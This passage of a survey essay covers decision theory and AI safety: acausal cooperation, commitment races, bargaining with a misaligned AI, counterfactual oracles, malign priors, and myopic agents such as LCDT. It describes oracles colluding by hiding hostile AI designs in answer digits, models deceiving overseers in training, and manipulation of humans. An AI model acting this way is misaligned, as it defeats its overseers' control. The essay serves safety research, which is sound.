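For less tidy cases, Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. He relies on a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi: if a compromise ranks one prospect above another only when at least one cooperator prefers it, the compromise must be equivalent to such a sum. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, but Oesterheld thinks agents should not favor themselves. Suppose each of two agents can either take x for itself or give the other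 slightly more than x. If both weight their own values more heavily, they will both take x and end up with less than if both had given.

Neutral weights are hard to define, however, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 changes none of its own choices but gives it 100 times the influence on the sum. Oesterheld's cake-sharing example shows a related problem. Three players with correlated choices can send each other cake but can't talk. (S is a strawberry cake and V a vanilla one.)

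| Player | Value of S and V | Starts with | Could end with | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 S, 1 V | 1 S, 2 V | 3, then 5 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 3 V | 1 S | 3, then 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 S | 2 V | 1, then 2 |

Everyone gains from this exchange, but everyone would also gain from infinitely many other divisions. Player 1 can't infer from her own gift what she will receive, because the others have different cakes and different tastes. Civilizations in different circumstances would have the same trouble deciding what counts as cooperating. They might instead share a more abstract decision, such as whether to adopt the compromise.

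In practice, Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. Above all, he recommends making sure that our descendants and future superintelligent AIs reason well about these questions, since they will be better placed to work out whom to help and how.

### Objections and replies

Most distant minds are nothing like human minds, so our choices may tell us very little about theirs. Oesterheld accepts that correlations will usually be weak but thinks the number of agents makes up for this. Suppose the choices of 99.99% of agents are unrelated to ours, and a billion other agents are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we should then expect ten million more cooperators. This is correct, but a large number of cooperators is not enough, as the table of suffering reducers and art lovers shows. If our choices correlate mainly with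 those of near copies, who already share our values, ECL gives us no reason to change what we do. Oesterheld doubts that this is our situation, because agents with any values can follow EDT. But nobody has measured how much of the correlation is with near copies and how much is with agents who have other values, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

He also considers negative correlations, where our cooperating makes others less likely to cooperate. These can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. In a large group, the average correlation can therefore be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

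Knowledge about other agents can remove the correlation between their choices and one's own. In one of Oesterheld's examples, each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. They get $38 each if all give and $5 each if all take. A postal worker with an almost perfect record then tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so EDT favors taking the $5. If the postal worker speaks to everyone, they all reason this way and nearly all take the money. Advanced civilizations may know a lot about agents like us, which would have the same effect. Oesterheld's remedy is to be updateless, so ECL in practice may require more than EDT.

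A more ordinary problem is that we don't know what distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural change give at least weak evidence about this. He also notes that if we are very unsure what a value system favors, it will affect our decisions little, however much weight we give it. This protects us from doing strange things for imaginary beneficiaries, but it also reduces the gains from trade, because distant agents are equally unsure how to help us.

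Some people think ECL resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Oesterheld replies that many small and mostly independent influences add up to a large and nearly certain one, just as a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, almost certainly contains many blue balls. This addresses doubts about each particular agent, but not doubts that apply to all of them at once, such as whether acausal reasoning is right. Someone who thinks it almost certainly wrong, and cooperates only because so much would be at stake if it were right, is still relying on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. And if the universe contains infinitely many agents, the totals may be infinite whatever anyone does, so comparing them requires a further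 theory.

A convinced causalist has no reason to join these bargains. CDT agents would commit in advance to cooperating with future copies of themselves, but Oesterheld points out that this doesn't extend to distant agents, who were not copied from the agent's future self.

The one-boxers' reply that acausal reasoners end up with more combines two claims, which *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* separates. Agents who follow an acausal theory do maximize expected utility if it is calculated with conditional probabilities or logical counterfactuals. It doesn't follow that they acquire more material resources or that competition favors them. In ECL, for example, a cooperator gives up resources at home, where rivals could overtake her, and any return arrives somewhere she will never see. She comes out ahead only if expected utility is calculated in a way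 that causalists reject, so the reply can't decide which theory is correct.

Interest in ECL has been limited. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor did some of the early research. CLR's *Overview* lists papers up to 2025 but states that ECL is not currently one of the group's priorities.

### Threats and commitment races

An agent that adjusts its behavior to what distant agents would do may also be open to threats from them. Blackmailers rarely bother with victims known to refuse, so agents have an incentive to commit early to refusing, but they have an equal incentive to commit early to making demands.

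Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past misbehavior created their situation. Such agents give in to credible threats, and make threats when they expect them to work. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

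Being first in these races depends on how little an agent thinks before committing, not on clock time. Agents learn about each other by thinking, and an agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before it has thought much, when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early to punish bullies severely. Their definitions of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each mistakes the other's reasonable request for bullying, and years later they go to war. Humans can rarely bind themselves so firmly, but an AI could do it by editing its own code.

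Yudkowsky replied that sensible agents would not race. Suppose two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. The second can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The $6 demand then yields slightly under $5 on average, so the first player gains nothing by making it, and the players still usually reach a deal. Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009 without much progress, was less sure that a general solution exists. Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about fully rational agents but worried that the first powerful AIs might make binding commitments before they are wise enough to make good ones.

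*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could resist distant influence by not simulating others until it has committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is only that the method could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

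### Critch's alternative: norms instead of deals

Critch thinks that people worry about acausal trade partly because they dwell on its worst cases, and that the standard story about simulations is misleading. He argues first that proofs take less computation than nested simulations, which have to contain simulations of simulations. He recommends Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be "both civilizations cooperate", and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose both are built so that □(□x → x) → x is provable. In words, they will cooperate if they can prove that a proof of their cooperation would lead to cooperation.

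1. By ordinary logic, x implies (□x → x).
2. So □x implies □(□x → x), because anything that provably follows from a provable claim is itself provable.
3. The way the civilizations are built guarantees that □(□x → x) implies x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □x → x.
5. This is now a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true.
6. By step 3, x follows, and both cooperate.

Like FairBot's reasoning, this avoids an infinite regress. It also requires facts about how the other side works, and a civilization that has never seen the other side will not have them.

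This is one reason to prefer Critch's further suggestion that civilizations should stop thinking about particular partners. They could instead ask what a very wide range of civilizations would approve of, and even which kinds of trade to boycott. He believes that moral philosophers have been doing something similar. His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, which one should cross only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Very different minds can easily notice boundaries, so they can arrive independently at a rule about them more easily than at a preference for paperclips.

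Some commenters were not persuaded. One suggested that if most civilizations lose control of their AIs, much of the "acausal economy" may consist of those AIs, whose norms are hard to guess. Another asked whether life would still count as normal if people who took the subject seriously spent most of their resources on it. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover or obey such norms, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

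### Could humanity bargain with a misaligned AI?

Nate Soares's 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues that if developers lost control of an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible, it would not leave humanity a small share of the universe, even if it followed a theory such as FDT. Some people hope that such an AI would do so in a spirit of cooperation. But FDT agents cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, and they defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Soares compares the rock to humans who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its side of a deal. The AI gets out either way, so it gains nothing by leaving them anything. Soares added that if people understood the AI's mind well enough to verify a promise, they could probably build an aligned AI instead.

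Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks this leaves out the best version of the proposal, in which the payment comes from worlds where alignment succeeds:

1. A civilization that has built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the universe runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI.
2. When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the civilization watches what it does.
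3. If the AI leaves the humans free on their planet, and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them, it gets ten real planets. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it harms the humans, or investigates first, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If it values planets equally and s is its probability of being in such a simulation, it should spare us when 10s > 1 − s, which means when s is above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival might agree to give up more. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it hands power to an aligned successor, offer it a 50% chance if it only spares humanity, and at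 most a 25% chance if it does neither.

The AI doesn't need an acausal theory to accept, because it is unsure where it is, like the participant who suspects that she is the predictor's simulation of her. But by the time humans can keep their promise, they have already survived, and keeping it causes nothing good for them. They are in the position of the agent in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. They will keep the promise only if they are updateless, feel bound by it, or care about people in less fortunate worlds. Matolcsi intends to keep it for the last of these reasons, but concedes that a total utilitarian, who wants as much value as possible overall, should think it a bad deal to give up ten planets to save one.

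In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares raises three difficulties with such bargains. One is that there may be too few survivors to offer enough in exchange. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that 20% of the worlds branching off from the present succeed, because the outcome may already be nearly settled. If success required 75 independent coin tosses to land in our favor, only about one branch in 38 billion trillion would succeed, and its inhabitants could hardly offer enough to secure a single star for the others. Matolcsi replies that we could instead consider the worlds branching off from two hundred years ago, when more could still have gone differently.

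Soares also doubts that survivors could guess which of countless possible goals an AI in another world has. This is an obstacle to trading at a distance, but in Matolcsi's scheme the simulators can see what each AI wants before rewarding it. Finally, Soares expects the survivors to have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi replies that a few committed people could supply all the resources the scheme needs.

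The remaining disagreement is mostly about s. Soares sees no particular reason to expect that simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi thinks that descendants of humanity have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate this period, and he published the post partly so that a future AI would find it and treat it as evidence. The proposal would take little effort and might work, but developers can't rely on it much. It depends on an AI committing itself before it investigates, and many people could die during a takeover even if the AI then kept the bargain. Matolcsi also recommends working to prevent a takeover by ordinary means.

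### Should developers shape an AI's decision theory now?

If ECL is right, a misaligned AI that cooperates with distant agents does less damage than one that doesn't, because some of those agents partly share our values. Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen used this argument on Manifund, a funding site, when seeking money for their research on how AI systems handle acausal interactions. They believe that an aligned AI could multiply the value humanity creates if it handles these interactions well, or lose everything humanity has if it handles them badly, for example by accepting a series of deals that each look good but together leave it worse off.

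They argue that the work is urgent because an early leaning towards CDT may be permanent. When a CDT agent chooses the decision theory of its successors, it chooses something close to CDT, and greater intelligence doesn't necessarily change this. AI systems may also influence what people think about decision theory, since few people have firm views on it and asking a chatbot is easier than finding an expert. Developers might push systems towards CDT without noticing, or deliberately, to make them easier to control. The team planned to test how training in one area, such as stated opinions about decision theory, affects behavior in another, and to offer developers training data.

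Thomas Larsen, who helped to fund the project, thought highly of the team but considered the subject so difficult that they might well make no progress, and he wasn't sure that progress would be good. Those are reasons to leave the subject to later generations, who could study it with the help of aligned AI. Critch's view that acausal considerations are not especially important for AI safety also supports waiting, and effort spent on them could have gone into alignment itself.

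Waiting makes sense only if people can still change course later. There is therefore a much stronger case for acting early to keep options open than for training AI systems early to practice ECL. The applicants themselves say they hope for a future in which nobody has locked in a naïve view. They have since moved some way towards waiting. In a later update on Manifund, they said they were focusing on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions with no checkable answer, so that AI assistants could help with the research.

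## Since 2017: AI systems that only answer questions

Developers who want help from a powerful AI without letting it act in the world could build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. An oracle can't move money or run other programs itself, but it could persuade the people who read its answers to do so. It is therefore safe only if it has no reason to manipulate them, and that can depend on its decision theory.

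### Self-fulfilling answers

Suppose people ask an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail this year. If nobody hears a forecast, the chance is 20%, and a public forecast of 20% leaves it there. A public forecast of 99% starts a run on the bank, and the bank then fails with 99% probability. Either forecast is accurate once published. But an oracle that tries to minimize its expected squared error will choose 99%, and so cause the run, only because the outcome is then easier to predict. Its expected squared error is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 with that forecast, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with a forecast of 20%.

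*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future dangers usually hope for warnings that lead someone to prevent what it predicts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume a dangerous oracle. It is superintelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Once released, it could give itself the highest possible reward, so an ordinary reward-maximizing oracle would give that answer.

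### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device occasionally hides it. This is an "erasure".
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
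4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle does best by reporting E(F | erasure), the expected value of the quantity F given that nobody reads the answer. In the bank example, it reports 20%. If the chance of an erasure is 1%, people can read 99 answers in 100. The oracle still has no causal reason to manipulate them, because nothing they do affects its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram where no arrow runs from the actual world, in which people read the answer, to the reward. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

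Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company number i earned 26 − i. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The correct public prediction was 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

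To get this safety, people must accept answers that describe a world in which nobody consulted the oracle. They must also be willing to test answers they never see. For example, an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment after its answer is erased.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. It must maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it might build up a dangerous message over several answers.

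### When several oracles reason alike

The safety argument for the counterfactual oracle requires that the expected value of F after an erasure be the same whatever the oracle wrote. This is true if only the effects of the hidden answer count, but it can be false if the answer also counts as evidence, because another oracle that reasons the same way may be giving answers that people read.

Armstrong raised this problem himself in 2019, in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each of two counterfactual oracles could include in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. The design could go in the least significant digits, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly. Many low-bandwidth oracles could do something similar by each contributing a fragment of the design.

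To illustrate the bargain, suppose each oracle has an independent 1% chance of erasure. After an erasure, an honest answer gets an average reward of 0.60 out of 1, and an answer with a hidden design gets 0.59. But if people read a design in the other oracle's answer, they build the AI, which makes the erased prediction exactly true, so the oracle that made the prediction gets 1. The table gives an oracle's average reward when its own answer is erased, since only those cases count for it.

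| | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle plants a design |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.6000 | 0.9960 |
| Plant a design | 0.5900 | 0.9959 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the players is a disaster for everyone else. An oracle scores slightly higher by answering honestly, whatever the other does, so CDT oracles answer honestly. FDT oracles that know they reason alike plant the designs, because each scores 0.9959 if both plant them and 0.6000 if both are honest. An EDT oracle also plants them if it thinks the other is more than about 51% likely to match its choice.

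Making one's own oracle follow CDT is not enough if other people's oracles follow different theories. Suppose the hostile AI makes an erased prediction come true only if that prediction also contains a design, and otherwise makes it worthless. A CDT oracle that sees from its partner's code that the partner will plant a design expects about 0.006 from honesty and 0.9959 from planting one too. The partner needs an acausal theory, or some other way to commit itself, but the CDT oracle responds to ordinary incentives.

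The simplest fix is for all the oracles to share one random device, so that every answer is hidden at the same time. Then no oracle is rewarded in a world where people read another oracle's answer, and planting a design always lowers an oracle's reward by 0.01. This also prevents a more ordinary failure, in which oracles learn to make manipulative predictions by training on outcomes that other oracles' published answers have influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned in 2017 that after an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world shaped by the second's answer. The fix works only if everyone who runs an oracle takes part.

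Another proposal combines FDT with CDT. The oracle first supposes that it, and every system that runs or anticipates its reasoning, will give a harmless default answer. It works out how the other oracles would respond, treats their responses as fixed, and picks its best answer. Since the others have nothing to gain from a partner that gives the default answer, they answer honestly, and so does the oracle. But an oracle that has committed to planting a design regardless can defeat this method, unless its partner recognizes the commitment as a ploy. An agent that reasoned this way would also two-box and defect against its copies, so it would prefer to build a successor that reasoned differently.

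A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes that each oracle suppose its own algorithm returns nothing wherever it runs, including inside the other oracles' simulations. With two oracles, each would then predict a world that contains only the other oracle, which is safe on its own. The same reasoning extends to any number of oracles. The proposal requires a logical counterfactual, so it faces Taylor's objection that nobody has a rule for deciding which other facts to change.

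The same commenter argues that the danger doesn't require acausal reasoning. For example, one oracle might predict share prices and another crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Both sets of numbers might encode the same hostile AI. In each simulation, people read the other oracle's numbers and build the AI, which then manipulates prices and harvests so that they encode it. Both predictions are therefore accurate, although neither oracle was trying to achieve anything. A pair of predictions that didn't encode an AI would be just as consistent, so the example shows that such a loop could exist but not that oracles are likely to produce one.

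Even a lone oracle may be manipulated by an AI that does not exist yet. Suppose people ask for the price of copper in ten years, and a hostile AI takes power before then. The AI could set the price to a number that encodes instructions for building it sooner, and an accurate oracle would report that number today. But the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and in that world the AI gains nothing by fixing the price. It would do so only to help its counterpart in the world where people did read the answer, like an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging. Asking only about the near future reduces this risk.

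### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a predictor with no goals could give manipulative answers, if the hypotheses it uses contain agents with goals. His argument concerns the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as an idealized way of predicting any sequence of data. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* lists some of the long discussion that followed Christiano's argument.

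The universal prior assigns a weight to every program that prints a string of 0s and 1s without receiving any input. A program n bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the totals for 01010 and 01011. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that, on any sequence a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly.

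The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones. A short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can therefore outweigh a longer one that models only what we want to predict. Mark Xu develops the argument from there in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life appears. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough for the rules of a simple universe, its starting state and a way of reading output from it.
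2. The inhabitants discover how simple their universe is. They infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives weight to programs that contain them.
3. They work out which features of their world such programs might print, and use those features to broadcast accurate predictions of our data. Their programs keep their weight as our evidence comes in.
4. When we face an important decision, they broadcast whatever prediction serves their own ends.

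An honest program needs many bits to pick out our data from everything else in our universe. The inhabitants save some of these bits by aiming only at decisions they care about. Xu guesses that they would concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on the one decision in a thousand that matters. This would save 30 to 40 bits, enough to multiply a program's weight by at least a billion.

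No signal passes from their universe to ours, so they affect the prediction only because someone here computes, or reasons about, the program that contains them. But inhabitants who follow CDT might take part if they suspect that they exist inside somebody's predictor, since their actions would then cause its output. Christiano imagines our descendants in this position in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. They find that physics is a tiny program and use a minute fraction of their resources to write messages in star-sized clumps of matter or build a quadrillion cameras, without ever learning whether any of it worked.

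A critic in the same discussion objects that the inhabitants can't observe which feature of their world the program prints, so their guesses can be no better than chance, however intelligent they are. Christiano replies that a program is even less likely to print the readings of one particular camera on Earth, which is what an honest program must do. The inhabitants can also write to many possible outputs at once.

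Xu also argues that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the betrayal follows from the inhabitants' plans and doesn't have to be written into the program. Rival civilizations would not necessarily cancel each other out either, since the simplest might dominate, or a hundred equally influential ones could each act with a probability of 1%.

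It is harder to say whether the inhabitants could understand users of the universal prior well enough to manipulate them, because no program can compute the prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one side doubts that the power needed to use such a method differs enough from the power needed to predict its users. The other replies that such differences are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others.

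Real predictors can only approximate the universal prior. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that limiting the programs' length and running time can preserve most of the prior's useful properties, so the argument might carry over. But a strict time limit would exclude programs that must simulate a universe until a civilization appears. The post is by a former skeptic who now gives the argument some credence because the universal prior ignores the fact that predictors are part of the world they predict, though many of the skeptic's reservations remain. A neural network can't simulate a universe, so the argument applies to one only if the network can represent the agents in such a universe with less computation, by reasoning about what they would do.

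Evan Hubinger and colleagues adapted the worry to language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A language model predicts how a text continues, so someone might give it the first page of an alignment paper dated many years from now and let it write the rest. The model then has to estimate who would have written such a paper. If it predicts that AI systems will be doing most research by then, and that some of them will be misaligned, an accurate continuation may be what a misaligned AI would write to mislead its readers. This version of the worry depends only on ordinary expectations about the future, not on a civilization in another universe. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a case closer to Christiano's, in which the model infers that a hostile AI may be simulating its surroundings.

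### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for a predictor that pursues no goals. LawZero is a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the team behind the paper. The proposal of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, has three parts:

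- Developers label every piece of training data either as an established fact or as something that somebody said. The predictor then learns to explain people's claims, not to imitate them.
- Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a given prior and a fixed dataset.
- Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

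Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people use it. They may train it to predict the effects of its own answers, but not keep one version over another because its published forecasts came true more often.

Bengio and colleagues define this formally as a symmetry. They consider relabelings of possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses. Training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence each step. If a predictor respects the symmetry between left and right, any pull it exerts towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5, so it can't steer the point to +5 from every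 position. It could still steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition also imposes no constraint where the past already determines the outcome.

This design handles self-fulfilling answers differently from the counterfactual oracle. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published the number q, and the separate code searches for a q that would then be correct. For the company that would have earned 6 if the forecast had been kept secret, the published forecast is 10.5. For the bank, both 20% and 99% would be correct, so the code must choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm.

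The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose released answers would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond a set limit:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their distance from the Bayesian posterior. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't prove it, and they say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

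Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and were independent of the others, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors within one network are unlikely to be independent, since a single misunderstanding about what hurts people could produce thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

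Christiano's argument is relevant here because the suggested prior favors short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can consider hypotheses about malicious agents without being one. They say that if such a hypothesis came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data, and the predictor would foresee the agents' harm and withhold its answers. This works if the hypothesis reveals what the agents will do. But in Christiano's scenario the agents choose the predictions, possibly including the estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues also use the posterior to define which predictors are dangerous, so a posterior under the agents' control could be classified as safe. They avoid this problem by assuming that the prior and the data are neutral, which is the point in dispute.

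The theorem covers only a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave groups of interacting predictors to future work. Consequence-invariant training removes the motive for the bargain Armstrong described, because a predictor that doesn't pursue rewards gains nothing from a design hidden in another predictor's answer. But the training doesn't rule out harmful loops between predictors that have no goals. If two systems publish forecasts about the bank, and each predicts that the other will forecast 99%, then 99% is the only accurate answer either can give.

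The check on each answer also uses a causal comparison. It estimates how the odds of harm would change if the system withheld only that answer and treated every other query as before. Suppose ten separately trained predictors are all inclined to give the same bad advice, and harm follows if at least five of them give it. Each system predicts that the other nine will give the advice, calculates that withholding its own answer would not change the odds of harm, and releases it. A check that treated the ten decisions as correlated would compare the odds of harm if all ten systems answered with the odds if none did, and could stop them from giving the advice.

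## Since 2019: agents built to ignore correlated decisions

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor with no aims. In 2019, Evan Hubinger suggested a different kind of safe system, which has aims but considers only its current step. Researchers call such an agent myopic.

They wanted myopic agents mainly as a defense against deception. A model with its own aims might behave well in training so that its developers deploy it, and only then pursue those aims. This means giving up something now for a larger benefit later, and a myopic agent doesn't care about later benefits. Myopia also helps with milder problems. For example, a far-sighted model that imitates a person might suggest a simple plan to her because she would be easier to imitate if she followed it. Demski's *IID vs Myopia* adds that a myopic objective can be right for a system that should make predictions without manipulating anyone.

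### Why short-sightedness is not enough

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, describe an agent that can press a button in each training episode. Pressing adds 1 point to the current episode's score and subtracts 10 from the next. A myopic agent counts only the current episode's score, which also depends on whether it pressed the button in the previous episode.

| | It refrained last time | It pressed last time |
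|---|---|---|
| Press now | +1 | −9 |
| Refrain now | 0 | −10 |

The developers want the agent to press, because an agent that passes up a point for the sake of the next episode might also behave well in training for the sake of what comes after training. A CDT agent presses, since pressing earns one more point in each column. But this is Newcomb's problem again, with the agent's earlier self in place of the predictor. By Lewis's rule, an EDT agent that doesn't know what it did last time will refrain if it thinks it is more than 55% likely to have made the same choice, so it acts as though it cared about its later selves even though it doesn't.

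Even a CDT agent may refrain from pressing if it is unsure which episode it is in. Suppose pressing loses the agent 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, including the current one if it comes that late. The agent will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past the thousandth episode. A model that can't tell training from deployment is in a similar position.

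Xu and Hubinger therefore suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory". They listed five requirements and checked CDT against them.

| Requirement | Does CDT meet it? |
|---|---|
| Defect against copies and take both boxes | Yes |
| Try to cheat on acausal trades | Yes |
| Never doubt who or where one is | Perhaps |
| Refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never become, or build, an agent that breaks these rules | No |

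CDT fails the last requirement because a CDT agent can gain by committing in advance to one-boxing. One commenter felt "a sense of doom" about relying on AIs that are dumb in some ways while they become more capable in others. The reply was that such an agent wouldn't consider itself dumb, and would think that agents who trade acausally were giving things up for nothing.

### Lonely causal decision theory

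Shimi and Hubinger (2021) proposed a theory of this kind in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The L stands for "lonely", because the agent decides as if it could not affect any other agent's choices or its own later ones. Like a CDT agent, it ignores mere correlations with other agents' choices, but it also ignores its causal influence on them. They thought deception was too hard to define precisely, so they tried to rule out something broader that includes it.

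An LCDT agent decides in five steps:

1. It draws a causal diagram of its situation, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another.
2. It marks every node that stands for an agent's decision, including its own later decisions.
3. It follows each path from its present decision to a marked node and cuts the last arrow.
4. Each of those nodes now lacks an input. The agent fills the gap with a fixed prior over what it will decide, which stays the same whichever option it is considering.
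5. It chooses the option with the best effects in the altered diagram, as under CDT.

One of their test problems, retold here with a story and simple numbers, shows how this prevents manipulation. An AI orders a woman's lunch on three days. On Monday and Tuesday, it knows what she wants and gets 1 point for each correct order. On Wednesday, it gets 10 points if its order matches her choice. She normally chooses between two dishes at random on Wednesday, but if both earlier lunches were wrong, she gives up and accepts whatever the AI picks.

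| Monday and Tuesday | Points so far | Expected points on Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| One right | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A CDT agent orders the wrong lunch on Monday and Tuesday so that the person it is dealing with will give in on Wednesday. An LCDT agent deciding on Monday removes the link between its order and her Wednesday choice from its causal model. If its prior gives a 25% chance that both the Monday and Tuesday orders are wrong, it assumes a 25% chance that she will give in, whatever it orders today. The right lunch is worth a point more, so the agent orders it, and it reasons the same way on Tuesday.

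LCDT also does better than CDT on the fifth requirement. In the test problems, an LCDT agent sees no point in rewriting its own code because it assumes that doing so wouldn't change its later decisions. A weaker version, which lets influence pass through one agent before cutting the arrows, manipulates people in the original version of the lunch problem and rewrites itself in most of the problems that allow it. As a commenter noted, the counterfactual oracle instead breaks the first link in the chain from an answer to people's decisions.

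LCDT doesn't give an agent good aims. In another test problem, an agent passes through a training stage and then a deployment stage but can't tell which one it is in. Misbehaving ends the run and earns 1 point in training or 4 in deployment. Misbehaving with 62.5% probability at each stage earns about 1.56 points on average, compared with 1 for always misbehaving. An LCDT agent always misbehaves, because it assumes that it can't affect what its overseer does in training. Hubinger wanted this result because, if an LCDT agent misbehaves in deployment only when it would also do so in training, developers can find and correct the problem before anyone relies on the agent.

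### Objections to LCDT

An LCDT agent acts on a model of the world that it knows to be false. Joe Collman, who debated the proposal with Hubinger, gave an example in which the agent burns a person's kite. The agent assumes that this can't change what the person does next, so it may be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this consequence, replying that the agent uses the false model only when it chooses and keeps an accurate one for learning about the world.

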